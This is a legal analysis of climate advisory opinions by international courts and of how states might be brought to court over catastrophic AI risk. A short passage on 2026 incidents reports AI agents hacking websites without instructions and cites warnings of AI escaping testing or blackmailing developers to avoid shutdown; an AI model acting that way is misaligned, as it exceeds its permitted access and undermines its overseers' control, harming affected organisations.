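The commission asked only what states must do about this pollution. EJIL: Talk!'s *"Stringent Due Diligence", Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* points out that the tribunal did not address the consequences of breaching those duties. The tribunal called the standard of due diligence "stringent" because the harm could be serious and irreversible, and held that a state's obligations under the convention go beyond its commitments under the Paris Agreement, as the Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS Advisory Opinion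 on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment* explains.

### The Inter-American Court

Any member of the Organization of American States can ask the Inter-American Court a question about human rights. Chile and Colombia did so jointly in January 2023. This court has by far the most open procedure of the three, because any interested person or group may send it written observations. Hundreds of scientists, Indigenous communities, companies and campaigners sent them, and many of them spoke at hearings in Barbados and Brazil.

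The Inter-American Court of Human Rights adopted advisory opinion OC-32/25 on 29 May 2025 and released it on 3 July. The court recognised a right to a healthy climate and required states to act with enhanced due diligence. It also recognised a peremptory norm, which no treaty can override, against human conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecological balance on which life depends. This is the closest any international court has come to a general ban on causing an ecological catastrophe, but the judges approved it by only four votes to three, and the ICJ did not repeat it in its own opinion three weeks after the release.

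### The campaign for an ICJ opinion

Palau tried to get an ICJ opinion on climate change in 2011 but failed to gather enough support. The successful attempt started in 2019 with law students in a Pacific island classroom, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). The students founded Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change and lobbied the region's governments. Vanuatu took up the idea and spent years seeking votes in the UN General Assembly.

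Vanuatu assembled a core group of 18 states from several continents, including Germany, to draft the question. The first part covered states' obligations under international law to protect the climate system, and the second covered the legal consequences for states whose acts and omissions have caused significant harm to it. The draft named no country. It listed human rights treaties, the law of the sea and the general duty to prevent environmental harm alongside the climate treaties, which made it hard for the judges to consider only the Paris Agreement.

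On 29 March 2023 the General Assembly adopted without a vote the request for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, with 132 states as co-sponsors. The United States had expressed doubts but did not insist on a vote. In contrast, the 1994 request for an opinion on nuclear weapons had divided the Assembly. Governments that might later resist the Court's answer had little reason to oppose the climate request, because it contained no accusation against any state and nearly every state could expect to argue its own view before the Court.

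Only states and intergovernmental organisations could take part in the proceedings. The judges admitted both the Alliance of Small Island States and OPEC, the organisation of oil exporters. Campaign groups also sent statements. These did not become part of the case file, but governments could cite them like any other publication. The students took part more directly by joining official delegations. One spoke for Vanuatu and another for the Pacific Community, a regional organisation. In December 2024 the judges heard 96 states and 11 organisations over ten days. IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) calls the participation record-breaking.

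| | ITLOS | Inter-American Court | ICJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | A commission of small island states | Chile and Colombia | UN General Assembly |
| Votes needed | None beyond the commission's members | None | A majority in the General Assembly |
| Subject of the question | Duties under the law of the sea | Duties under human rights law | Duties under all international law, and the consequences of breach |
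| Could private groups make formal submissions? | No | Yes | No |
| Request | December 2022 | January 2023 | March 2023 |
| Opinion | May 2024 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| Time taken | 17 months | Almost 30 months | Almost 28 months |

Part of the delay at the ICJ came from three deadline extensions, which the Court granted mostly because small states and their organisations had asked for more time. The opinion took about six years from the students' first meetings, which would be far too slow for an imminent danger.

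### What the ICJ held

All the judges supported every part of the ICJ's formal answer, which appears with the reasoning in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

The judges relied primarily on the IPCC's reports, which the participants agreed were the best available science (paragraph 74), so they did not have to choose between rival experts. Governments had already been able to object, because the IPCC's member countries review each summary for policymakers line by line (paragraph 60). The judges also met a group of IPCC authors six days before the hearings (paragraph 33).

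The Court rejected some governments' argument that the climate treaties contain all the relevant law, so that a state that complies with them owes nothing more (paragraphs 162–171). It found no conflict between these treaties and other rules, and no sign that states had meant the treaties to displace those rules. The general duty to prevent significant environmental harm therefore applies as well, and it binds states that never joined the climate treaties.

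Other governments said this duty covers only damage that one country does directly to another, such as fumes drifting over a border. The Court rejected this argument, citing its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion (paragraph 134). It also held that the duty begins before any harm has occurred, as soon as there is a risk of significant harm (paragraph 274). Whether there is such a risk depends on both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be (paragraph 275).

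This combined test is much more favorable to claims about catastrophic risk than the victim test of the human rights bodies, which is limited to the risk to each applicant. Under paragraph 275, the size of the disaster counts as well as its probability, so a state might have to take strict precautions even if the probability is low. But the Court gave no formula for weighing the two and set no minimum probability.

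The Court called the due diligence standard for climate change "stringent" (paragraph 138), citing ITLOS. States must pass suitable laws and enforce them, seek the scientific information they need, and assess the risks of major projects. A state fails in its duty if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks" (paragraph 294), a phrase from the 2011 seabed mining opinion. How much a state must do depends on its means, so the Court expects more from rich countries.

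**Private companies.** The Court found that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate companies under its jurisdiction (paragraph 428), so no one has to show that the companies acted on its behalf. Several governments had argued that they were not responsible for emissions from businesses and households, which produce most of the total, but the Court considered this irrelevant. Granting fossil fuel exploration licences or subsidies may also be unlawful (paragraph 427).

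**Uninjured states.** The Court held that states owe their duties to protect the climate to all other states (obligations *erga omnes*), because all states have a common interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas (paragraph 440). Any state may therefore hold another responsible, even if it has suffered no damage. An uninjured state can demand that the other stop its unlawful conduct and promise not to repeat it. It cannot claim compensation for itself, but it can ask for reparation for those who were harmed (paragraph 443).

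**Causation.** A state can break international law without causing any damage (paragraph 433). A claimant has to prove causation only if it wants reparation, and then it must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the unlawful conduct and its loss (paragraph 436). The Court said the claimant must show first that climate change contributed to a particular event or trend, which scientists can often establish, and then how much of the damage is due to the defendant, which a court has to decide case by case (paragraph 437).

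The second step could leave a claimant with very little. Suppose a storm does $100 million of damage to a harbour and scientists attribute half of it to climate change. The defendant has produced 5 percent of the world's emissions, but only a fifth of those resulted from breaches of its duties, since emissions are not unlawful in themselves. If a court simply divided the damage in proportion, the defendant would owe:

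$100 million × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2 = $0.5 million

These figures are invented. The Court did not prescribe this or any other method, but it said judges may award an approximate sum in exceptional cases where the extent of the damage is uncertain (paragraph 454).

When a danger might leave nobody to compensate, the rules on uninjured states matter more than the rules on reparation. Together, paragraphs 274, 433 and 443 would let a state demand that another stop a dangerous activity before anyone has been hurt. That state would still need a court with jurisdiction. The UN's framework convention on climate change gives the ICJ jurisdiction only over states that have separately accepted its jurisdiction, and hardly any have.

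### What could apply to other dangers

Some of these findings rest on customary international law, while others rest on the Paris Agreement or on unusually strong agreement about climate science.

| Finding | Basis | Could it extend to other dangers? |
|---|---|---|
| States must prevent significant environmental harm, even before any has occurred | Custom | Yes, if the danger is to the environment |
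| States must regulate private companies | Custom and earlier judgments | Yes, wherever there is a duty to prevent harm |
| States must assess risks and heed plausible warnings | Custom | Yes, if the danger is to the environment |
| Any state may complain of a breach | Common interest in the atmosphere and other global commons | Probably, if the danger is to a global commons |
| The standard of diligence is stringent | Undisputed science and the seriousness of the harm | Perhaps, if the possible harm is grave enough |
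| National climate plans must together be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C | Paris Agreement | No |

The word "environment" is the main limit on the duty to prevent harm. A reactor accident that contaminated the sea would clearly fall under the duty, and so would a runaway strangelet, if anyone could show a real risk of one. It is less clear whether the duty covers a danger that reaches people without first damaging nature, such as an attack on hospital computers. A claimant could rely on an older and broader rule the Court quoted, that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States" (paragraph 272). But the Court used that rule in this opinion only to explain where the environmental duty came from.

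The stringent standard would also be hard to transfer to other technologies. The judges imposed it after finding that the risk to the climate was "indisputably established" (paragraph 137), and no scientific body whose summaries governments approve line by line has reached a similar finding on most other feared technologies. A claimant without the support of such a body would have to argue from the severity of the harm and from plausible warnings. Paragraphs 275 and 294 support that argument, but a defendant could answer that its own experts find the warnings implausible, and an advisory court has no ready way to settle the disagreement. Anyone planning to request an opinion about AI might therefore do well to start with the scientific assessment.

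### Criticisms and replies

Many lawyers found the opinions too general. Both ITLOS and the ICJ told states to exercise stringent due diligence without saying how much any state must cut its emissions, and a government can accept both opinions and still insist that its current policy is enough. The ICJ explained that due diligence depends on each state's circumstances, so only a court examining a particular state can say what that state must do (paragraphs 137 and 300). The Court was more specific where it had a treaty to interpret, holding that governments do not have complete freedom over the content of their national climate plans and that each plan must reflect the state's highest possible ambition (paragraphs 245–246).

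A related complaint is that the ICJ found no state in breach. Some participants had wanted it to identify specific breaches, but it declined because the General Assembly had asked only about the law in general (paragraphs 106–108). The Court had good reason to be careful, since condemning a state in an advisory opinion when that state had not consented to a lawsuit would get around the consent rule, and the next request would have far fewer than 132 sponsors. The Court left such findings to later cases and said that it was not prejudging them.

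The criticism about displaced people is stronger. The Court gave only one paragraph (378) to people who flee abroad from the effects of climate change. Following the UN Human Rights Committee's decision in *Teitiota*, it held that a state must not send someone back to a country where there is a real risk of irreparable harm to their right to life. It did not explain when conditions become bad enough, which country should admit those who leave, or what status they would have there. Its defenders can say that the question did not mention displacement. The Inter-American Court went further and told states to create legal routes such as humanitarian visas.

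The ICJ also did not decide when a state owes human rights duties to people outside its territory, the issue on which the young people in Portugal had lost. It said that it "need not determine" this because each treaty has its own rules (paragraph 402). The opinion does not give individuals a general right to sue, and whether they can sue depends on the treaty they invoke (paragraph 111).

One participant objected that the Court would be making law if it answered at all. The judges replied that they were stating existing law, even where they had to specify its scope (paragraph 48). In places, it is hard to distinguish stating the law from making it. For example, before 2025 several governments sincerely disputed that the duty to prevent harm covered the climate, and they can no longer do so with much credibility.

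### The General Assembly's response

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution welcoming the ICJ's opinion. ICLRC's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 80/263* describes the resolution as the first major international instrument to carry the Court's findings into politics. Vanuatu introduced it for a core group that included Kenya, Singapore and the Netherlands, according to *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026), from the Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office. The resolution calls the opinion "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law", as IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* reports.

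The UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026) records a vote of 141 states in favour and 8 against, with 28 abstaining and 16 not voting. The eight opponents were Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* (2026). None of them had forced a vote on the question three years earlier.

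Vanuatu's majority also required concessions. Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg, of the campaign group World's Youth for Climate Justice, count eleven rounds of informal consultations before the vote. France 24's *UN General Assembly backs world court climate ruling, US among nations opposing* (2026) reports that major emitters used their influence to tone the text down. Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) welcomes the resolution, which endorses the Court's account of the law, but calls it flawed because the follow-up it starts is not allowed to assess whether states comply or determine who is responsible.

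### Use by other courts

An advisory opinion can gain binding force indirectly when a judge with jurisdiction relies on it. The ICJ gave "great weight" to the ITLOS opinion on the law of the sea (paragraph 338), so the small island states' request to ITLOS helped their later request to the ICJ. The European Court of Human Rights also drew on the new opinions in its ruling on Norway's oil licences.

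The clearest example from a national court concerns Bonaire, a Caribbean island of about 26,000 people that belongs to the Netherlands. Greenpeace and several islanders sued the Dutch government for doing too little to protect the island from rising seas and heat. In 2024, the District Court of The Hague rejected the islanders' own claims but let Greenpeace continue, much as the European Court had done with the four Swiss women and their association.

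In January 2026 the Dutch court ruled that the government had violated the human rights of Bonaire's residents, and had discriminated against them by preparing for climate change later and less thoroughly on the island than in the European Netherlands. It ordered the government to put emission targets for the whole economy into law within 18 months, and to carry out an adaptation plan that includes Bonaire by 2030. The judges relied mainly on the European Convention on Human Rights and the Swiss precedent, and used the ICJ's advisory opinion to help establish what the climate treaties require. The opinion did not decide the case, since Greenpeace had sued before the ICJ answered and had a strong case without it, but the ICJ's reading made it harder for the government to argue that its targets were a purely political choice.

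The opinion has had much less effect on the United States, the largest historical emitter. The country left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and announced the same month that it would also leave the UN's framework convention on climate change. According to the ICJ, a state outside these treaties still has the same customary duties as other states. If it does not cooperate with the treaties' members in an equivalent way, it also has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies meet those duties (paragraph 315). But the United States does not accept the optional clause, so another government would have trouble finding a court to hold it to that burden.

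## Bringing an AI risk before the courts that exist now

No international court seems to have decided a case about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity, but they cannot rule it out.
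2. The precautionary principle belongs to general international law and covers this risk, so states may not wait for proof.
3. The right to life obliges each state to protect people from the danger, including by regulating private companies.
4. Human rights bodies already have the power to hear complaints against states that fail to do so.

### Testing the four steps

The first step is the easiest to defend. The article cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey asked whether such a catastrophe was plausible, not how likely it was, so it supports little more than the claim that experts cannot rule out the danger.

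A coherent explanation of how AI could be dangerous would satisfy some courts. Gabriele Schröter's complaint about a particle collider failed in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court because she had no such explanation. Someone who fears AI can cite a large literature on how people might lose control of an AI system, and many prominent scientists take that risk seriously.

The second step depends on the status of the precautionary principle, which courts have left unsettled. Druzin and colleagues extend the principle from the environment to public health and then to dangerous technologies in general, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology. But the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, whom they cite, thought in 2007 that the principle covered only the environment in general international law.

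The article also favors requiring AI developers to prove that their products are safe, because developers know the most about them. Judge Weeramantry reasoned this way in 1995, when he dissented from the dismissal of New Zealand's request about French nuclear tests. The article concedes that this version of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof under their river treaty. A claimant would do better to rely on due diligence, which requires a state to respond to plausible warnings but doesn't require anyone to prove that a product is safe.

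The third step is to deal with the fact that human rights treaties bind states and not companies. Under the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights, companies are expected to respect these rights, but the principles are not legally binding. A state, however, must protect people even from threats it did not create, including those that do not come from human beings. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights applied this duty to a mudslide in Russia. For dangerous activities, the court expects the state to regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision.

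It is less clear how much evidence of danger triggers the duty. When someone complains that the police failed to protect a person from an attacker, the European Court asks whether the police knew or should have known of "a real and immediate risk" to that person's life. Druzin and colleagues argue that a lower standard applies to hazards that threaten society at large, and rely on cases about a rubbish tip, a reservoir and a gold mine. But in each case the judges were assessing, after the harm, what the authorities should have done. Methane had exploded at the tip and killed 39 people, the reservoir had flooded people's homes, and cyanide had spilled from the mine. These cases support an early duty to regulate, but they do not show that a court would enforce it before an accident.

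In *Billy v. Australia*, the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life 10 to 15 years away but found no violation of the right to life.

The fourth step is the weakest. The article is right that human rights bodies avoid the problem of finding a court with jurisdiction over a general principle, and that climate campaigners have used them. But it barely discusses who may complain, the question on which most of the nuclear applicants failed. The European Court's exception for associations so far covers only climate change. The article also treats it as clear that a state must protect people abroad from threats that start on its territory, although the European Court has rejected this.

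### The case against regulating too early

John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while experts disagree about whether it poses an existential risk. He would therefore postpone regulation aimed at that risk until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of a Washington technology policy think tank, warn that "exaggerated fears" lead governments to put up unnecessary barriers. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said a California AI safety bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction".

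These critics have a good point about the harm restrictions can do. Delaying a medical AI system may also lead to deaths, so a government could defend a permissive policy under the same right to life that its opponents invoke. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, encouraged states in 2021 to use AI to protect that right, for instance against disease outbreaks. A judge deciding whether to stop a training run would have to weigh people who might die in an AI catastrophe against patients who might die without a new treatment, with no reliable figures for either group.

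Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whom McGinnis cites against the precautionary principle. Sunstein thinks the principle can paralyse governments, but he accepts it for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. In such cases he wants regulators to choose the cheapest effective measures, without insisting that the benefits exceed the costs.

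McGinnis makes a strong argument against a general halt to AI development. His argument is much weaker against requiring an independent examination of a powerful system before its developer trains or releases it, because the examination would produce some of the knowledge he wants regulators to wait for.

### Warnings and incidents in 2026

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026) quotes him as asking, "where is the action?" He said AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. He also called for agreed international limits, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), but he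 cannot sue anyone or request an advisory opinion.

Nine days later, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama.

On 23 September the heads of two leading AI companies spoke at the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Fan's *AI巨头联合国发声* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI did not want laboratories in San Francisco to make the most important decisions alone. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, told the Council that the danger was real and imminent.

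A claimant could use these statements in court. CERN always maintained that its collider was safe, whereas the heads of AI companies have warned governments about their technology. After September 2026 a government can hardly claim ignorance of the danger, which matters for any duty that begins when a state knows or should know of a risk. The statements would not prove that a particular system is dangerous. Bengio's description of the danger as imminent would not be enough to meet the test from the Swiss reactor cases, because applicants must also show that the danger threatens them personally.

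Lawyers had meanwhile begun to discuss smaller harms that had already occurred. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (2026), by Tsvetelina van Benthem on EJIL: Talk!, lists several. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) compromised Hugging Face, which makes tools for AI developers. In September, news organisations reported that other OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and that one had hacked an Australian government website without instructions. Anthropic reported its fourth such incident the same month.

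Van Benthem asks whether a state can violate another state's sovereignty through an AI system without intending or foreseeing it. A state violates another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity or interfering with functions that belong to its government. Hacking a government website might qualify, but only if a state was responsible. Talita de Souza Dias and Rashmin Sagoo argued earlier on Just Security that existing law forbids governments to use AI to interfere in elections or attack critical services. In the incidents of 2026, the agents belonged to private companies, so a foreign government would have to argue that the United States had failed to supervise them.

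Even then, Australia would need a court that could hear the case. It has accepted the ICJ's optional clause, but the United States has not, so Australia could not use that clause to sue the United States over the hacked website.

### Which courts five governments have accepted

Most companies that build the most capable AI systems are in the United States and China, with some in Britain, France and Canada. As of late 2026, these countries had accepted the following procedures:

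| Country | Optional clause of the ICJ | Individual complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee | Regional human rights court |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No |
| China | No | No; it has not ratified the underlying treaty | None exists for China |
| United Kingdom | Yes, with six months' notice and broad exclusions | No | Yes, the European Court |
| France | No | Yes | Yes, the European Court |
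| Canada | Yes, with six months' notice and several exclusions | Yes | No |

The United States accepted the optional clause until the 1980s. In 1984 Nicaragua sued it at the ICJ over its support for armed rebels, and the next year the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing its acceptance.

One international procedure is open against the United States. As a member of the Organization of American States, the country has to answer petitions that any person or group can file with the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The Commission applies a 1948 declaration of rights to countries that, like the United States, have not joined the regional human rights treaty. It can recommend changes and ask for urgent measures, but it cannot refer a case against the United States to the Inter-American Court. The US government regards neither the declaration nor the recommendations as binding.

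The Commission has also been cautious about global dangers. In 2005 the Inuit leader Sheila Watt-Cloutier petitioned it on behalf of Inuit in the American and Canadian Arctic, blaming the United States for the effects of climate change. A year later the Commission refused to process the petition, saying it could not determine from the information provided whether the facts would amount to a violation. A petitioner who feared an AI catastrophe would have less evidence of harm than the Inuit, who could describe melting ice and damaged houses.

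### Two attempts to stop a training run

In this hypothetical case, a company announces on 1 January that it will train a new model from 1 March to 30 June. It expects the model to do most AI research without human help. In a leaked memo, its staff estimate a 1 percent chance of losing control of the model, with worldwide consequences. The government of the country where the company operates has not ordered an independent assessment. An island state and a woman who has always lived there both want to stop the training. The state is outside the Commonwealth and accepted the optional clause ten years ago.

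If the company is in the United States, the island state can file an application at the ICJ, but the case can't proceed unless the United States consents to jurisdiction. No widely ratified treaty gives the Court jurisdiction over AI safety. Even a favorable judgment might not help much. After Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, it asked the Security Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

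The resident can petition the Inter-American Commission. She would have to argue that the United States owes duties to people on a distant island because it controls the source of the danger, an argument the Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion supports. She would also have to sue in American courts first, or show that they would take too long. If the Commission accepted her case on both points, it could ask the United States to have the training paused. In 2002 it asked the United States to have the legal status of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay determined, and the government replied that the Commission had no authority in the matter. So even if the Commission does not reject her petition at an earlier stage, as it did the Inuit petition, she is unlikely to get a remedy.

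If the company is in the United Kingdom, the island state can rely on the optional clause, but it has to give six months' notice. A notice sent on 2 January allows it to sue on 2 July, two days after the training ends, so the claim to stop this training run fails at jurisdiction as well. During those six months, the British government could also change its declaration to exclude disputes about AI. An island state in the Commonwealth, such as Tuvalu or Barbados, could not sue, because Britain excludes disputes with present and former Commonwealth members.

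The notice period is the main obstacle here, because the ICJ can act quickly once it has a case. In March 1999, Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. The Court ordered provisional measures the next day, but Arizona executed him anyway.

Suppose that Britain waived the notice. The island state would probably have standing, because its survival is at stake, but urgency would be harder to establish. Although the training would begin within weeks, the Court would have to decide whether a 1 percent chance makes the risk real and whether the catastrophe would come before its final judgment. The leaked memo would help prove that the company had recognised the danger, though Britain could present other experts who considered the estimate far too high.

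The most likely remedy would be an order to assess the system and consult the island state, like the one Ireland obtained over the MOX plant. A stronger order would bind the British government but not the company. Ministers would need a power under British law to stop the training, and the company might be able to continue it in a data centre abroad.

The resident cannot complain about Britain to the UN Human Rights Committee. The European Court of Human Rights would lack jurisdiction over her claim because she lives outside British territory and control. If she moved to London, the court would have jurisdiction, but she would have to prove that the training threatened her in particular, even though it threatens her neighbours just as much.

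People who challenge a decision made about them personally do much better in court. In June 2022 the European Court of Human Rights told Britain not to deport an Iraqi asylum seeker on a flight due to leave for Rwanda that evening, and the flight never left.

| | Island state v. United States | Resident v. United States | Island state v. United Kingdom | Resident v. United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
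| Forum | ICJ | Inter-American Commission | ICJ | European Court of Human Rights |
| Jurisdiction | **Fails:** no consent | Arguable | **Fails:** notice period outlasts the training | **Fails:** she lives abroad |
| Standing | Probably | Doubtful | Probably | No, even if she moved to Britain |
| Urgency | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Proof | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete |
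| Remedy | Binding order, but the US can veto enforcement | **Fails:** recommendations only | Probably assessment and consultation | Binding judgment; Britain would usually choose the means |

The resident would have a better chance if the company were in France or Canada. Both countries allow individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee. The Committee said in General Comment 36 that states must address activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people abroad. She would still have to use the French or Canadian courts first and show that she was a victim, and the Committee's views would not formally bind either government.

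### Years in court and months between models

AI companies now release new models much faster than most courts decide cases. Anthropic, for example, published the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The following table shows how many two-month intervals of this kind would fit into earlier proceedings:

| Proceeding | Duration | Two-month intervals |
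|---|---|---|
| European Court's refusal to stop the collider | 3 days | Less than 1 |
| Law of the sea tribunal's order on the MOX plant, from the start of the arbitration | Under 6 weeks | Less than 1 |
| Provisional measures for The Gambia | About 10 weeks | 1 |
| Notice that Britain and Canada require | 6 months | 3 |
| ICJ opinion on climate change | Almost 28 months | About 14 |
| WTO panel on modified crops, from the first complaint | About 40 months | About 20 |
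| The Gambia's judgment against Myanmar | 7 years | About 42 |

A claim against one model or training run would usually lose its purpose before the final judgment, as the Tahitian complaint about nuclear tests did. A complaint that a state has no system for assessing powerful AI would stay relevant for longer, because each new model would be another example of the same failure. A claimant should bring this kind of complaint if possible, and request provisional measures for anything that cannot wait.

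Slow proceedings also have an advantage. Evidence about AI changes so quickly that a judgment based on the facts of 2026 could be badly out of date by 2028. A judgment requiring states to keep their risk assessments current would avoid this problem.

### Evidence that companies and governments keep secret

The physicists who debated the collider published their calculations, so critics could check them. An AI company's most important evidence may include unpublished test results, records of a model's behaviour during training, and plans for its successor, all of which the company can treat as trade secrets. If the government has tested the model, it can also claim national security. The public learned of some of the 2026 incidents because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them, but outsiders cannot tell how many others occurred.

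Former employees of AI companies could give a claimant witness statements, though confidentiality agreements may limit what they are willing to disclose. Digital Journal's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports that a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could escape human control.

The ICJ can ask a government for documents but cannot force it to produce them, and it has no power over companies. Its first case, *Corfu Channel*, set precedents that help both states seeking evidence and states withholding it. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Because Albania controlled the area and Britain could not investigate freely, the Court let Britain rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence. But when the judges asked Britain for its naval orders, Britain refused on grounds of secrecy,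 and the Court did not hold the refusal against it.

The European Court of Human Rights is stricter. Governments must cooperate with its investigations, and in 2013 it found that Russia had broken this duty by withholding a secret decision about the Katyn massacre, the Soviet killing of Polish prisoners in 1940. It held that a government cannot rely on a secrecy classification without giving the court a convincing reason.

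A claimant can reduce the problem by arguing that the government never assessed the risk, rather than trying to prove how dangerous the system is. The claimant then needs to show only that there were plausible warnings and that no adequate assessment followed. This gives the government a reason to produce its evidence, since a secret assessment cannot help its defence unless the judges see at least part of it. But the government can respond with a poor assessment, perhaps one that the company wrote, and the court would again have to judge its quality.

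### Asking for an advisory opinion on AI

An advisory opinion would avoid most of these obstacles. It could establish that states have a duty to assess and supervise dangerous AI systems, and claimants could then rely on that duty in national courts, but it could not stop a training run.

The UN General Assembly is the most suitable body to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion. A request needs only a majority of the members voting for or against, and no state has a veto. In 1994 the Assembly requested the nuclear weapons opinion by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. The Security Council could also ask, but it has requested only one opinion, in 1970, and the United States or China could probably block another. Among the UN agencies, UNESCO might ask what the law requires of states that apply its recommendation on the ethics of AI. If it asked about the general duty to prevent a catastrophe,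 the ICJ would probably find the question outside the agency's scope, as it did with the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons.

The Inter-American Court would be easier to reach, because a single government in the region could request an advisory opinion. The court can interpret the 1948 American Declaration in such an opinion, so it could address duties that apply to the United States. The United States would almost certainly say the opinion did not bind it.

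A workable question should ask about the duties of states and not about the probability of extinction, which judges cannot determine. It should also name no country or company. One possible version is:

> (a) What does international law require states to do to prevent AI systems developed under their jurisdiction, including by private companies, from causing serious harm to other states and to people abroad?
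>
> (b) What risk assessment, supervision and information sharing do these obligations require where scientists disagree about the danger?

Adding a part on the legal consequences of breaches, as in the climate request, would make the opinion more useful to claimants, but the request would probably get fewer votes.

Governments would object that the danger is hypothetical. The ICJ dismissed a similar objection in 1996, when some states called the question about nuclear weapons vague and abstract. It also rejected the argument that an advisory opinion might disrupt disarmament talks, so proposals for an AI treaty would probably not prevent the court from answering a question about AI. A stronger objection is that no law on AI exists yet. The judges could rely on human rights and on general duties that states owe one another, but the duty to prevent harm is best established for the environment.

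The political objections would be harder to overcome. According to Kommersant's *ИИ немедленно выпал* (2026), when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for limits on AI in September, President Trump refused to support a slowdown because he feared losing the technology race to China. The Chinese government saw the companies' call as an attempt at unfair competition. Both governments could easily object to a request for an opinion on the same grounds.

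There may still be enough support elsewhere. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN that month for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. But a government that calls for coordination in a speech has not promised to vote for a request, and small states that hope for American or Chinese investment in AI may abstain.

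Supporters would also have to consider the risk of a disappointing answer. The UN's AI panel has not given the ICJ a scientific basis comparable to the IPCC's reports. The judges might therefore say only that states must exercise due diligence, and governments would reply that they already do. It would be safer to wait until the panel has published findings that most governments accept, but waiting a year would delay an opinion that might already take more than two years.

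By early December 2026, no authorised body appears to have requested an advisory opinion on catastrophic AI risk from any international court.

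## Dispute settlement and prosecution under AI treaties, signed and proposed

Governments that sign an AI treaty can name a court in it to settle their disputes. Each state would then consent by joining and could not refuse once accused, which would remove the obstacle that stops most claims under existing law. The main AI treaty signed so far instead leaves disputes to negotiation, and the most detailed proposals for a stricter treaty leave them either to negotiation or to a council of governments.

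### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, the parent organisation of the European Court of Human Rights, adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024. According to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the convention covers AI use by public authorities and private actors, and sets up a Conference of the Parties as its follow-up mechanism.

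Under Article 29, states that disagree about the convention must seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including through the conference. The conference can help them reach a friendly settlement and can recommend an interpretation, but neither side has to accept its recommendation. The clause sets no deadline. A government accused of breaking the convention can keep the dispute from reaching judges by withholding its consent. The Gambia, by contrast, could sue Myanmar because the Genocide Convention lets either side take a dispute to court without the other's further consent.

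The AI convention requires each state to offer domestic remedies to people whose human rights an AI system has violated, including a way to complain to a national authority. No international committee hears their complaints. Someone in a Council of Europe member state can still apply to the European Court over the same facts, but must rely on the European Convention on Human Rights and pass its victim test. The AI convention might help such an applicant indirectly, as the Aarhus Convention did when the Court cited it in granting standing to the Swiss climate association.

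The convention would be hard to use against a dangerous training run because it does not apply to national defence or, in general, to research and development on systems not yet available for use. It does cover such research when testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, and a claimant could argue that training a dangerous model is one of those activities.

States may also choose how they deal with companies. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to private companies, and the EU will do so through its own AI Act. Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". Another government would therefore find it easier to accuse Norway than Ukraine of failing to control a company.

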